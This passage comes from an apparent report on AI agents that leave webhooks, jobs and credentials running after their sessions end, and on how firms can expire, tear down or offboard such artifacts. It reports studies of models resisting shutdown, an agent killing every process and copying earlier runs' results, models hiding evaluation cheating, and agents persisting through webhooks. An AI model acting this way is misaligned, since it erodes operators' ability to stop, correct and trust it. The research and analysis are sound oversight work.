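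He borrowed his remedy from internet routing. A misconfigured network can send a packet of data round in circles, so each packet carries a limit on how many times machines may forward it, and a machine that receives a packet at its limit discards it. An agent would similarly stop after a certain number of steps and wait for a person to restart it. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others, and an agent labelled with a million steps would look suspicious.

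Pausing an agent is gentler than discarding it, as a network does with a packet that reaches its limit, and it would catch some leftovers that a time limit on credentials misses. But the number of steps is hard to choose. At 256, the number Zittrain mentions for packets, an assistant that wakes every half hour would reach the limit in just over five days, while a job that runs once a night would take over eight months. A difficult repair could reach it in one session, since an agent may make hundreds of tool calls.

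It also isn't obvious what would keep the count. A packet carries its own count, but the webhook in the sales export starts a new session, where the count would presumably restart from zero. The limit would work only if each new session inherited the previous session's remaining steps. An agent that started ten helpers would have to divide its remaining steps among them, or it could multiply its allowance by ten.

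Standards bodies have since taken up expiry more readily than step limits. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for agents' logins at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. According to API Evangelist, the draft recommends short-lived credentials for agents, requires an explicit expiry and discourages permanent keys. But according to a summary by the vendor TapPass, the credentials rotate automatically. If so, the 15-minute token above would comply, and the agent could still keep its access for years.

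Larsson (2026), in *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)*, comes closer to what Zittrain wanted. Each agent has a signed document with an expiry date and a review date. In the example, an agent that handles invoices gets three months. A suspended agent may not resume until its principal authorises it. However, Larsson uses suspension for agents that seem to be exceeding their mandate, while Zittrain would also stop one that was behaving well. No IETF working group had adopted the proposal when it appeared in April, and it was due to expire on 5 October 2026, because IETF drafts last six months at most unless somebody updates or replaces them.

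An IETF session in July 2026 covered six patterns, including a long-running agent with an authorisation checkpoint, which resembles Zittrain's pause. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* records a participant asking what gap the work was meant to fill, so a common standard probably won't arrive soon.

Some products already have built-in limits. Claude Code sets a hard seven-day expiry on session-based tasks, while Springdrift's hourly cap on self-started work resets without anyone's approval.

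### Disposable environments

Giving every artifact its own date is a lot of work. It is often simpler to let the agent work in an environment that the firm destroys afterwards. This is usually a container, which separates programs from the rest of a computer while sharing its operating system, or a virtual machine, which runs an operating system of its own. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Start clean.** The firm creates the environment from a saved image that holds only the software the task needs, with nothing from earlier runs.
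2. **Grant limited access.** The agent gets copies of the relevant files, a short list of services it can reach, and credentials issued for this task alone.
3. **Record from outside.** The harness saves its log somewhere the agent can't change it.
4. **Export approved results.** A person or an automated check examines the proposed changes, and only those on an approved list leave the environment.
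5. **Destroy the rest.** The firm deletes the environment, including its processes, schedules and local accounts, and withdraws the task's credentials.

If the agent had repaired the sales export this way, the retry process would have disappeared without anyone knowing it existed. The nightly job, which the firm wanted to keep, would also have disappeared if it were in the container's own crontab. To keep it, the agent would have had to submit the schedule as one of its results, and an employee would have had to approve it and install it on the firm's server. This is less convenient, but it requires the handover that the agent skipped in the original repair.

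The same idea can work for individual files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for coding agents that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them. If the user does nothing, the original files stay as they were. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still uncommitted, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about as often as without the system (99%) and interrupted the user less. But YoloFS covers only local files, so it can't remove an account at another company.

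### What teardown does not reach

Teardown works on whatever is inside the environment. Many of the artifacts in this reference are outside it:

| What remains | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and registrations at other companies | The account and webhook at the supplier | Deletion at the supplier |
| Credentials that work elsewhere | The service account's key, if somebody has copied it | Withdrawal by the system that accepts the key |
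| Messages | An email asking a partner to send files every week | A second message, if the partner acts on it |
| Purchases | Ten years of prepaid computing | Cancellation, if the seller allows it |
| Exported files | An approved script that adds a schedule when someone runs it | A check before export, or removal afterwards |
| Memory kept by the harness or its provider | The note about the service account | Deletion in the agent's settings |

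Exported files are easy to overlook because someone has approved them. An employee may read the corrected export script and miss a line that adds a crontab entry on the server where the script runs. Before export, reviewers therefore have to check for anything that could start a process or grant access, as well as for mistakes in the repair.

Teardown can make an outside artifact harder to remove. If the only copy of the agent's password for the supplier is inside the container, destroying the container leaves the webhook in place and deletes the easiest way to log in and remove it. The firm should have outside registrations removed or moved to an account it controls before it destroys the environment.

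Chan and colleagues treat voiding or undoing an agent's actions as a separate kind of infrastructure, called rollbacks. Some actions cannot be rolled back. Zhong and colleagues write that a leaked credential "cannot be unread", though the firm can replace it so that the leaked copy stops working. A fresh environment also does not prevent agents from repeating what earlier ones did, as OpenAI found when agents rebuilt their message board within days.

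### What coding agents keep

Most people run coding agents on their own computers, where the agent's changes are supposed to remain, rather than in an environment that they later destroy. Many coding agents offer a sandbox, but it mainly restricts which files a command can reach, and any changes the agent makes within those limits remain.

Zhong and colleagues compared six popular coding agents. Codex and Cursor turn on the sandbox by default, but may offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot in VS Code have a sandbox that the user must turn on, and OpenCode has none. Closing the program may discard some leftovers and only pause others. Closing Claude Code, for example, discards its background commands but pauses its recurring tasks.

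The researchers also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 42% of the 207 reports that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on. People don't usually post about sessions that went well, so this isn't the share of all sessions. But it suggests that deleting the project folder and starting again would leave many problems in place.

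### Leaving the cleanup to the agent

An agent could instead clean up after itself. It may know what it created because it has just done the work, and it could remove the webhook at the supplier while it still has the password. But agents make serious mistakes when they delete things.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents AI research problems based on recent papers. In one run, Claude Code noticed duplicate Python processes and tried to clear them and start again, but its command killed every Python process on the machine, including the agent itself. Wanting a fresh start was reasonable, but the agent didn't distinguish the processes it had started from the others. The researchers saw this only once in more than 35 runs. They recommend that agents be able to see and stop only the processes they started.

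In the other case, an agent working on a different problem couldn't produce some data it needed, so it searched the disk and found five folders that nobody had removed after earlier runs. It copied about six megabytes of finished results from one of them into its own work. Garikaparthi and colleagues call this cheating, because earlier agents had computed the results. This happened while they were setting up the benchmark, and they fixed it before the final runs by separating the workspaces. Asking each agent to clean up would have been a weaker fix, because an agent that forgot or crashed would have left its results for the next one.

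Agents in the same study also misjudged which processes were still useful. One checked a stalled training log at least six times over eight hours and decided that the computer was probably just slow to write the output, although the training had crashed. Another saw empty logs from three jobs, assumed they had failed, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Agents that make such mistakes might keep a dead process or kill a working one if asked to clean up.

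The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues include worse accidents. One agent, asked to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder.

It makes more sense to divide the cleanup. The harness can end the processes it has recorded for the session, and teardown can remove the environment, both without the agent's judgement. The agent can list what it set up elsewhere and remove those items one at a time under supervision. The list should be saved outside the environment before the agent starts removing anything, so that a person can finish the job if the agent crashes.

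### What default expiry costs

The most obvious drawback of expiry is that it can stop useful jobs. If every job gets a 30-day limit, one that produces a quarterly report will expire before its second run, and the firm may not find out until the report is due. In Larsson's invoice example, the review begins only eight hours before the agent's authority ends, so invoice processing could stop if the reviewer is ill that day. The limit should be longer than the interval between runs, and the owner needs a reminder well before it expires.

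Expiry can also trigger other artifacts, as disabling the service account too early would. If the nightly job logs in with the service account's key and that key expires on day 90, every later export will fail and trigger the webhook until someone notices. A firm that sets expiry dates should therefore set triggers to expire before the credentials that ordinary work depends on.

Teardown can also destroy evidence. Garikaparthi and colleagues used a separate program after each run to check the agent's logs, its saved versions and the files it had changed for signs of cheating. They would have had much less to check if they had destroyed everything as soon as the agent stopped. The log needs to outlast the environment and have its own retention date. If the firm suspected a break-in, it would want to keep a copy of the whole machine, disconnected from the network.

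Useful knowledge disappears too. Larsson proposes that a retiring agent write a "testament" for its successor, with lessons such as which supplier keeps sending badly formatted tax details. This could save the next agent a lot of work, but the testament is also a memory note, so it could pass on an instruction to use the service account along with the useful advice. Someone would need to check it before the next agent reads it.

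Owners may also renew jobs out of habit. Zittrain describes a user who grants an app whatever permissions it requests to see a hamster dance. Zhong and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead people to approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off. A job renewed this way looks supervised for another term, even though its owner hasn't reviewed it.

People may approve renewals partly because approval is the safer choice for them. If they renew a useless job, probably nothing happens, but if they let a useful one lapse, they may get the blame. A firm can reduce that risk by suspending a job when its term ends and keeping its settings for another month. An unsure owner could then let the job stop and see whether anybody complained, because restoring it would take a minute. This would work badly for backup jobs, since the firm might discover the mistake only when it needed the data.

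The agent's default expiry dates shouldn't apply to systems that have been properly handed over. Once an owner accepts a website, they decide how long it runs, and it shouldn't go down because an agent gave it 30 days. The defaults are for everything nobody has accepted, such as the retry process and the webhook. Even there, they only limit how long an artifact can act without supervision. During its 90 days, the service account's key works for anyone who has it, and nobody responsible at the firm knows it exists.

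## What do employee departures and abandoned cloud resources show?

Offboarding, the routine firms use to end access that departing employees no longer need, is much older than AI agents. Cloud computing has added experience with storage and web addresses that outlast the projects they served, and researchers have measured some of the damage.

### When an employee leaves

Suppose the employee who asked for the sales export resigns. Offboarding typically has five steps:

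1. The personnel department tells the IT department who is leaving and when.
2. IT looks up the accounts, keys and devices that the person has.
3. IT disables the accounts and withdraws the credentials at the agreed time.
4. A colleague takes over the files and systems that the person controlled.
5. Somebody checks later for access that the others missed.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency, covers these steps mainly in two controls. Under PS-4 (personnel termination), an organisation disables the person's access, revokes their credentials, holds an exit interview and recovers property such as keys. It also keeps its own access to the systems the person controlled. Under AC-2 (account management), it appoints account managers, tells them when someone leaves or an account is no longer needed,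 and reviews the accounts regularly. NIST lets each organisation set its own deadlines, so the limit for disabling access could be an hour or a week.

In large organisations, news of an employee's departure may arrive late or never reach everyone who needs it. NIST therefore suggests automatic alerts, or software that disables the person's access directly.

Parts of AC-2 apply even when no one has left. An organisation can disable accounts that have expired, have been inactive for too long or no longer belong to anyone. It can also set temporary accounts to end automatically after a fixed period, "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". NIST exempts accounts that staff keep for special tasks or network failures, since these often go unused for long periods.

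The same catalogue lists a control titled "Time Limit on Process Execution Without Supervision", so limiting how long processes run unsupervised was part of ordinary security before AI agents became a concern.

In the sales export, offboarding would handle the employee's own account well but the agent's artifacts badly. The service account (c) isn't in the employee's name, so IT wouldn't find it by looking up the employee. The firm couldn't keep access to the webhook (d) because it never had any. Only the employee had read the message about the nightly job (a), so after they leave, nobody would know about the job, even though its crontab entry would be unchanged.

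A move to another team can have the same effect and is easier to miss. NIST has a separate control for transfers, in which the organisation checks whether the person still needs each kind of access.

### How cloud resources lose their owners

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and databases that a customer can create in a minute or two. Removing them takes longer, because somebody has to remember that they exist and check that nothing depends on them. When a project ends or the person who created a resource leaves, the resource often stays. The firm keeps paying for it from a central account, and nobody who sees the total bill knows what each item is for.

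One common response is to tag each resource with its owner, as AWS recommends. A firm can also block the creation of untagged resources. But tags go out of date when people leave, and an agent could list its user as the owner of a resource the user doesn't know exists.

With a budget, the firm sets a spending limit for a project, and the provider sends an alert when the bill approaches it. The alert can reveal a forgotten group of expensive machines, but a small storage folder might cost too little to trigger one.

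The third response is to delete cloud resources automatically, either when a default expiry period ends or when nobody claims them. But deleting a resource can create a different kind of leftover.

### The address that outlived the website

Suppose a firm hosts a product's website at a cloud provider, under a name it chose there. The firm also adds a record to the internet's naming system that sends visitors from its own web address to that name. When the product ends, the firm deletes the website but forgets to delete the record. The name at the provider is free again, so a stranger can claim it. Everyone who visits the firm's address then sees the stranger's content.

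Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, measured how often attackers do this. They started in 2020 with about 1.5 million web addresses that pointed to cloud services and belonged to large companies, governments, universities and popular websites. The list grew to 3.1 million over three years. They regularly saved copies of each site, looked for similar changes across many sites at once, and checked suspicious cases by hand.

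The researchers found 20,904 hijacks, equivalent to about 0.7% of the addresses on the final list. A third lasted more than 65 days. Attackers had taken over at least one address at 31% of the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest US companies, and one organisation had more than 100 of its addresses abused. The true total may be higher, because the researchers could have missed hijacks that matched none of their known patterns. Most of the researchers are academics, though one worked for the security company IONIX.

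About 75% of the abuse was search-engine spam, in which attackers use a trusted organisation's address to raise their own pages in search results. Earlier researchers had feared more dramatic attacks. Frieß and colleagues also found stolen cookies, which can let a thief into a visitor's account, and fraudulent security certificates.

The attackers chose targets that were easy to take over. Earlier work had concentrated on numerical internet addresses, which providers hand out from a large pool, so getting a particular one takes repeated attempts. The researchers found no cases of attackers taking over these addresses. The attackers preferred resources they could claim by typing in the old name.

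The study also found that 72% of hijacked addresses hosted in the cloud answered a ping, a basic check of whether a machine responds, while 89% answered a request for the web page itself. A clean-up program that relied on pings would wrongly mark some working websites as dead, and a firm could easily delete them by mistake.

### What people still request from abandoned storage

*8 Million Requests Later*, by the security company watchTowr, describes a similar test with storage. From November 2024, the company's researchers registered about 150 abandoned Amazon S3 buckets, which are named containers for files. Software makers, governments and open-source projects had once used them. Over two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests for files such as software updates, programs and settings for security equipment. Some requests came from government and military networks.

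These numbers come from watchTowr's own logs. The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets* gives the same totals, but it took them from watchTowr. Other organisations' actions support the general account. Amazon took nearly all the buckets out of circulation, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA removed a link to one of them from its website.

The researchers never sent anything malicious, so the 8 million requests measure exposure rather than abuse. One machine can make thousands of requests, and some of the programs would have rejected a file without the right digital signature. The company also sells products that look for this kind of weakness. The hijacking study provides stronger evidence of real abuse.

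The requests are still useful evidence about persistence. Houseparty, a social app, stopped working in 2021, yet requests for files in its storage bucket came from almost 3,000 internet addresses. Many were automatic update checks from programs that had presumably been making them unnoticed for years. Another bucket was no longer mentioned in its project's documentation after March 2015, but people were still requesting programs from it nine years later. Nobody outside Amazon knows exactly when its owner gave it up.

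The exercise cost a little over $400, including the logging, or less than $3 a bucket. A spending alert would be very unlikely to catch an expense that small.

Schneier on Security's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* (2025) adds that developers who abandon a bucket can no longer send a fix to the programs that still check it. Returning a bucket is also difficult. watchTowr had to find the right person in an organisation of perhaps 20,000 people, and the wrong person could have misused the bucket.

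The sales export could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the firm retires the server that receives the webhook's messages and lets its web address lapse, but the registration at the supplier remains. Whoever claims the address next would receive a message each time the export failed. They might learn something about the firm's systems, and the firm would have no record of it. The firm should delete the registration before it gives up the address. If the supplier won't cooperate, it would be safer to keep the address unused.

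### How many agents sit unused?

Most of the current figures on agents come from companies that sell security products. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes a report by Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Of the agents that were switched on, 76% had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days.

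An outsider could have started about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that accepts messages without a code proving who sent them. That is roughly 19 of every 100 enabled agents if Arrakis counted agents as dormant after 60 days. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could make the agent run. An agent started this way still has whatever access its stored credentials give it.

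An idle agent may still be needed. One that prepares a quarterly report would be idle for about three months between runs, so it could appear in the 76%, but not in the 44%. The 44% might still include an agent that prepares the annual accounts or waits for a rare emergency. Neither figure should include weekly or monthly agents that are running on time.

Disuse doesn't seem to make agents much easier to start. Across all agents, 22.9% had at least one insecure trigger, which is close to the share among dormant agents. The main difference is probably that fewer people would notice if a dormant agent started working.

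Arrakis benefits when firms worry about forgotten agents, and its customers may not resemble other companies. Its chief executive says that nobody removes unused agents because "in most companies nobody owns" them. This explanation is plausible, but the percentages measure how long agents have been idle, not whether anyone owns them. They also exclude the jobs and accounts that agents create.

Delinea, which sells access-control software, surveyed IT and security leaders. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. The AI's access doesn't necessarily last forever, since some organisations remove it on a schedule or at the next audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect their tools. Almost all the leaders (99.7%) had a formal policy on what data AI could access,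 so evidently nearly all of those without automatic removal had such a policy too.

The leaders also can't report on tools they don't know about. In the same research, 76% of employees said they had used AI tools on work systems without approval.

The closest to an independent figure comes from the SANS Institute, which mainly trains security staff. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that 92% of organisations in the SANS survey don't replace machine credentials on a 90-day cycle, often because they fear breaking something. By that standard, the service account's key, which expires after 90 days, is better managed than most. SANS also found that manual reviews and requests don't scale to large numbers of machine accounts. Its credential figures cover all machine accounts, including those that no agent uses.

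A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance found that many organisations lack an up-to-date inventory of their agents. Zenity, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey.

### Where agents differ from employees

Employees usually leave a firm once, on a known date. An assistant with OpenClaw's default heartbeat can finish 48 sessions a day, so a firm with 1,000 of these assistants could have 48,000 session endings a day, more than any IT department could treat as departures. The harness can withdraw a session's temporary access automatically, but a person has to decide when the whole assignment is over, which may be months later.

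Identity is a harder problem. Offboarding works because the firm knows which accounts belong to the person leaving, but many agents log in as their user and may inherit permissions the user has collected over years in different jobs. Disabling a departing employee's account also stops agents that rely on it, but while the employee still works there, the firm can't disable the account to stop an agent without locking out the employee too. Logs may also show the same name for the employee and the agent. Only 36% of the IT respondents in Delinea's survey could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorised it.

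Agents can also open accounts that don't appear in any personnel system, such as the one at the supplier. Employees do this too when they sign up for an outside service with a work email address and tell nobody. The firm can ask a departing employee about such accounts, and perhaps phone that person a month later. After an agent's session ends, the firm has only the agent's logs and notes. NIST acknowledges that some people leave without an exit interview, for example because of illness. An agent that crashes likewise stops before the firm can ask about its accounts.

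### Which practices carry over?

All five steps have a useful counterpart for agents, although some need considerable changes:

| Step | For an employee | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Personnel reports the departure | The harness reports the end of a session, and the owner reports the end of the assignment |
| List | Accounts in the person's name | The inventory, and accounts under the agent's own identity |
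| Disabling | Block accounts and withdraw credentials | Disable triggers first, then credentials |
| Transfer | A colleague takes over | A named owner accepts the artifact, or it ends |
| Check | Look for accounts that still work | Look for later logins and runs, including at other companies |

The most useful addition would be to connect the inventory to the personnel system, because every artifact needs an owner and owners leave. If the employee who ordered the export resigns, the firm could automatically receive a list of everything recorded under that name and reassign each item or let it end. Departures are the only event in this area that firms already record fairly reliably, because they have to stop paying people who leave.

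Under AC-2, an organisation also changes the password of a shared account when someone leaves the group that uses it. If an agent has read a shared password during a repair, the firm should do the same when the assignment ends, because the password may now be in the agent's log or memory notes.

NIST's rule on accounts without a user would also work well for agents. It would flag the service account on its first day, if somebody had listed it. The rule on inactivity is less reliable. It would catch many of the agents in the Arrakis study, but it would also flag some that are only waiting for the end of the quarter. It would miss an export job that runs every night, even if nobody has opened the file it produces for two years.

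## Must the agent have intended to persist?

A firm disables a former employee's account whether or not the person meant to keep using it. With AI agents, however, people often care about intent. An agent that forgot to delete a webhook seems to have cleaned up poorly, while one that registered the webhook to keep itself running seems to have escaped supervision. Perhaps only deliberate persistence should count.

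Asking whether an agent intended to persist requires a meaning of "intend" that doesn't depend on whether a program has a mind. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the word in a restricted sense, in which an agent intends the state of the world it plans towards. In this sense, the agent intended to persist if it planned for the webhook to keep working.

### Five origins of one webhook

The supplier's record of the webhook (d) could look the same in all five of these cases:

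| Origin | What happened during the repair |
|---|---|
| Sought to continue | The agent registered the webhook so that it would run again |
| Means to the task | The agent expected the export to fail again and wanted a later session to fix it |
| Forgotten | The agent registered the webhook to test the failure message and never deleted it |
| Product default | Software that the agent installed registers a webhook automatically |
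| Planted text | A help page that the agent read contained an outsider's instruction to register it |

The firm could look for four kinds of evidence. The first is the agent's written reasoning, if the harness kept it. A remark about future failures would suggest that the agent was protecting the export, and an unfinished plan to delete the webhook would suggest that it forgot. If an outsider planted the instruction, it should appear in something the agent read.

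Concealment is harder to interpret. An incomplete final report is weak evidence of it, because agents leave out so much anyway. A misleading name or a deleted log would be stronger evidence. Even a false denial can be an honest mistake. Grok Bot denied check-ins that came from a built-in feature, and it may have had no record of them.

The firm could also delete the webhook and see whether the agent restores it. A forgotten webhook would probably stay gone. One that came from a product default would return whenever someone reinstalled the software, whichever model the firm used. But if the agent restored it, the firm still wouldn't know whether the agent wanted to keep running or wanted the export to work. For example, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after losing it, but they also used such boards to help one another with their tasks.

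Finally, the firm could give the agent one command that removes everything it set up. An agent that had merely forgotten to clean up would presumably use it. To find out whether the agent was protecting the export, the firm could also tell it that an engineer will handle any future failures. If the agent still kept the webhook, it would be more likely that the agent had sought to continue.

### Do models act to avoid being stopped?

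Experiments on shutdown use a similar method, changing the instructions or the task to see whether a model still resists. The best known is a 2025 study by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

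When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate of interference fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that the models should comply even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a rate of up to 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere, so some versions of the instruction evidently worked much worse.

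Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It comes from a single study of one task, which involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that continued despite explicit instructions came from one model. He also finds the basic result unsurprising, since the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and hadn't suggested that a shutdown would do anything worse than interrupt them.

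His fourth criticism relies on a follow-up experiment. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning and an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clearer instructions that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
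| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown notice only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work first. In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

The final condition is the most useful for separating the origins. A model that wanted to keep running for its own sake would have reason to resist after the task as well as during it, but no tested model resisted afterward. The team concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does, though it doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival. The team didn't test Grok 4, which had resisted the most. The clearer instructions also explained how to comply, so they changed two things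 at once.

In the discussion below the post, a member of the team distinguishes a model that avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task from one that has learned to preserve itself whenever it can. A critic replies that the worry was always about the first kind, because almost any task gives an agent a reason to stay on. If the critic is right, an agent that leaves a webhook in place to protect the export isn't necessarily less dangerous than one that seeks to keep running.

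*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest results. The researchers inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and logged what seven models tried to do next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of those based on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% of those based on sessions with real developers.

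The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they planted a stop request in data the agent read, where stopping was the mistake. These are the Terminal-Bench results:

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
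| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent can therefore disobey many requests because it is cautious about who is asking. Fable 5 continued after 23% of the unsigned requests, but it also ignored nearly all the planted ones and obeyed every request whose signature it could check.

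Caution doesn't explain every case. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the signature. In the main trials, models complied most often when the message said the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is consistent with agents continuing for the sake of the task, since a cancellation removes that reason to continue but still ends the session.

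Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. An agent that stopped immediately but had already registered a webhook would get the same score. None of these experiments measured what agents leave running, so they are only indirect evidence about persistence.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and judged self-preservation "weakly plausible". They mean that some evidence supports it but has significant flaws, not that the probability is low. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and they did not consider any of the studies a strong guide to real-world use.

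An agent might also keep something running for another agent's sake. Fortune describes a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human behaviour or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Either explanation would complicate the five origins.

### What a model's stated reasons can show

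Agents that didn't stop often gave no reason for continuing. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the non-compliant responses contained no justification. Without the signature check, agents kept working without formally deferring or refusing in 77% of the non-compliant responses across both benchmarks.

When agents did give reasons, they often mentioned the task, nearly finished work or doubts about the request. None of the study's named categories is a wish to keep running, although the "other" category could include such cases. Biyani and colleagues used a separate model to assign one reason to each response, and they say these labels don't establish the agents' underlying motives.

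A model may also leave out reasons that count against it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an AISI finding from July 2026 that every frontier model tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it. So a model's failure to mention such reasons isn't good evidence that it had none.

An agent's explanation can mislead even when it is incriminating. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that treated continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, a model acting as a university help-desk assistant argued for being kept running during an account migration, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Such arguments show what the training taught a model to say, but they don't prove that it would secretly leave a process running.

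Models may also treat a shutdown notice as a possible test. When Gemini didn't comply immediately, its reasoning included doubts about whether the notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of cases, and in 89% of the smaller number of cases that followed an advance warning. An agent that treats a shutdown as a puzzle might respond differently to a real shutdown.

Uuk and colleagues recommend behavioural tests of deception over self-reports, but behavioural tests also have limits. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) tests whether a small model chooses to continue or stop in invented scenarios, and cautions that choosing to continue doesn't demonstrate a motive.

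*Existential Indifference* describes a test in which a model decides on a software upgrade, once as the current system and once as its possible replacement. If the model exaggerates the costs of switching only when it would be replaced, the researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation. A firm could similarly ask an agent whether to delete its own webhook or an identical one left by another agent, and compare the answers. A difference would be evidence of bias, but an agent that always keeps useful webhooks would give the same answer both times.

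### Three possible rules

Under an intent rule, an agent breaks the rule only if it planned to leave something running. Under an effect rule, any artifact that can act outside a responsible person's knowledge or control counts as a breach, whatever the reason. A mixed rule uses the effect to decide whether there is a breach and intent to decide how serious it is.

The intent rule would leave much of the firm's problem unsolved, because a forgotten webhook can start a session at midnight just as a deliberate one can, with the same access to the sales system. The rule would also be little help when the firm finds the webhook and has to decide whether to remove it.

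In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that courts routinely infer it from conduct. In one American case, a man claimed he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court rejected the argument because it judged his intent by what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict companies, even though companies have no minds.

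The US Model Penal Code, which Gervais and Nay discuss, ranks states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. An agent that leaves a webhook so that it can run again resembles someone acting with purpose. Leaving one to protect the export is closer to knowledge, and forgetting to remove one is closer to negligence. If the agent persisted because of a product default or planted text, the intent of the product's maker or of the outsider who planted the text is more relevant.

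*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that standards based on a "reasonable person" or a "guilty mind" can't simply be applied to AI agents. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin think that requiring intent could let companies avoid liability by using AI. They suggest presuming that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or asking whether the people behind it took reasonable care.

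Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law sometimes protects people who meant no harm because a stricter standard could deter people from innocent or valuable activity. They see no reason to extend this protection to today's programs, which have no personal freedom to protect. Heavy fines for every forgotten job could still deter firms from useful automation, which is an argument for keeping penalties for small breaches light.

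### Litter and escape

An effect rule could still punish some litter less severely than escape, depending on how long the artifact lasts, what it can reach and how hard it is to remove. The retry process (b), which ends at the next reboot, would then be a minor breach, and the webhook, which the firm can't delete, would be a more serious one.

Even when two artifacts have the same effect, intent matters because it helps predict what the agent will do next. If the agent forgot to remove a webhook, the firm may only need to delete it and add a cleanup step. If the agent hid the webhook and restored it after it was removed, the firm should expect another attempt and may need to stop using that agent.

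Distinguishing effect from intent also helps when an agent is simply confused. In the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses whose reasons the researchers could label. These were still failures, because the agent hadn't stopped, but the obvious remedy is clearer options.

The objection that nobody can verify intent is partly right. Courts usually have witnesses and a history of behaviour, while a firm may have only one webhook and an incomplete log. However, a firm can rerun an agent's session hundreds of times with different instructions, which a court can't do with a person. The results would be informative, although the agent might behave differently if it recognised the test.

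*Towards Responsible AI* proposes measuring intention from behaviour, using the highest probability with which an agent could have reached an outcome. If the agent consistently kept the webhook active when it had easy alternatives, that would suggest intent. If nobody was looking for the webhook, it would probably have stayed active whatever the agent did, so the fact that it did would be very little evidence of intent.

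Under the mixed rule, the firm can remove the webhook before anyone decides whether the agent intended to persist. Investigators can later judge how serious the breach was from observable conduct, such as hiding the webhook, restoring it or ignoring a clear instruction to remove it. An agent's wish to finish its task shouldn't excuse any of these. A firm or developer also shouldn't get a lighter penalty because it kept no logs, since that would give it a reason to avoid finding out what its agents did.

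### Who answers for it?

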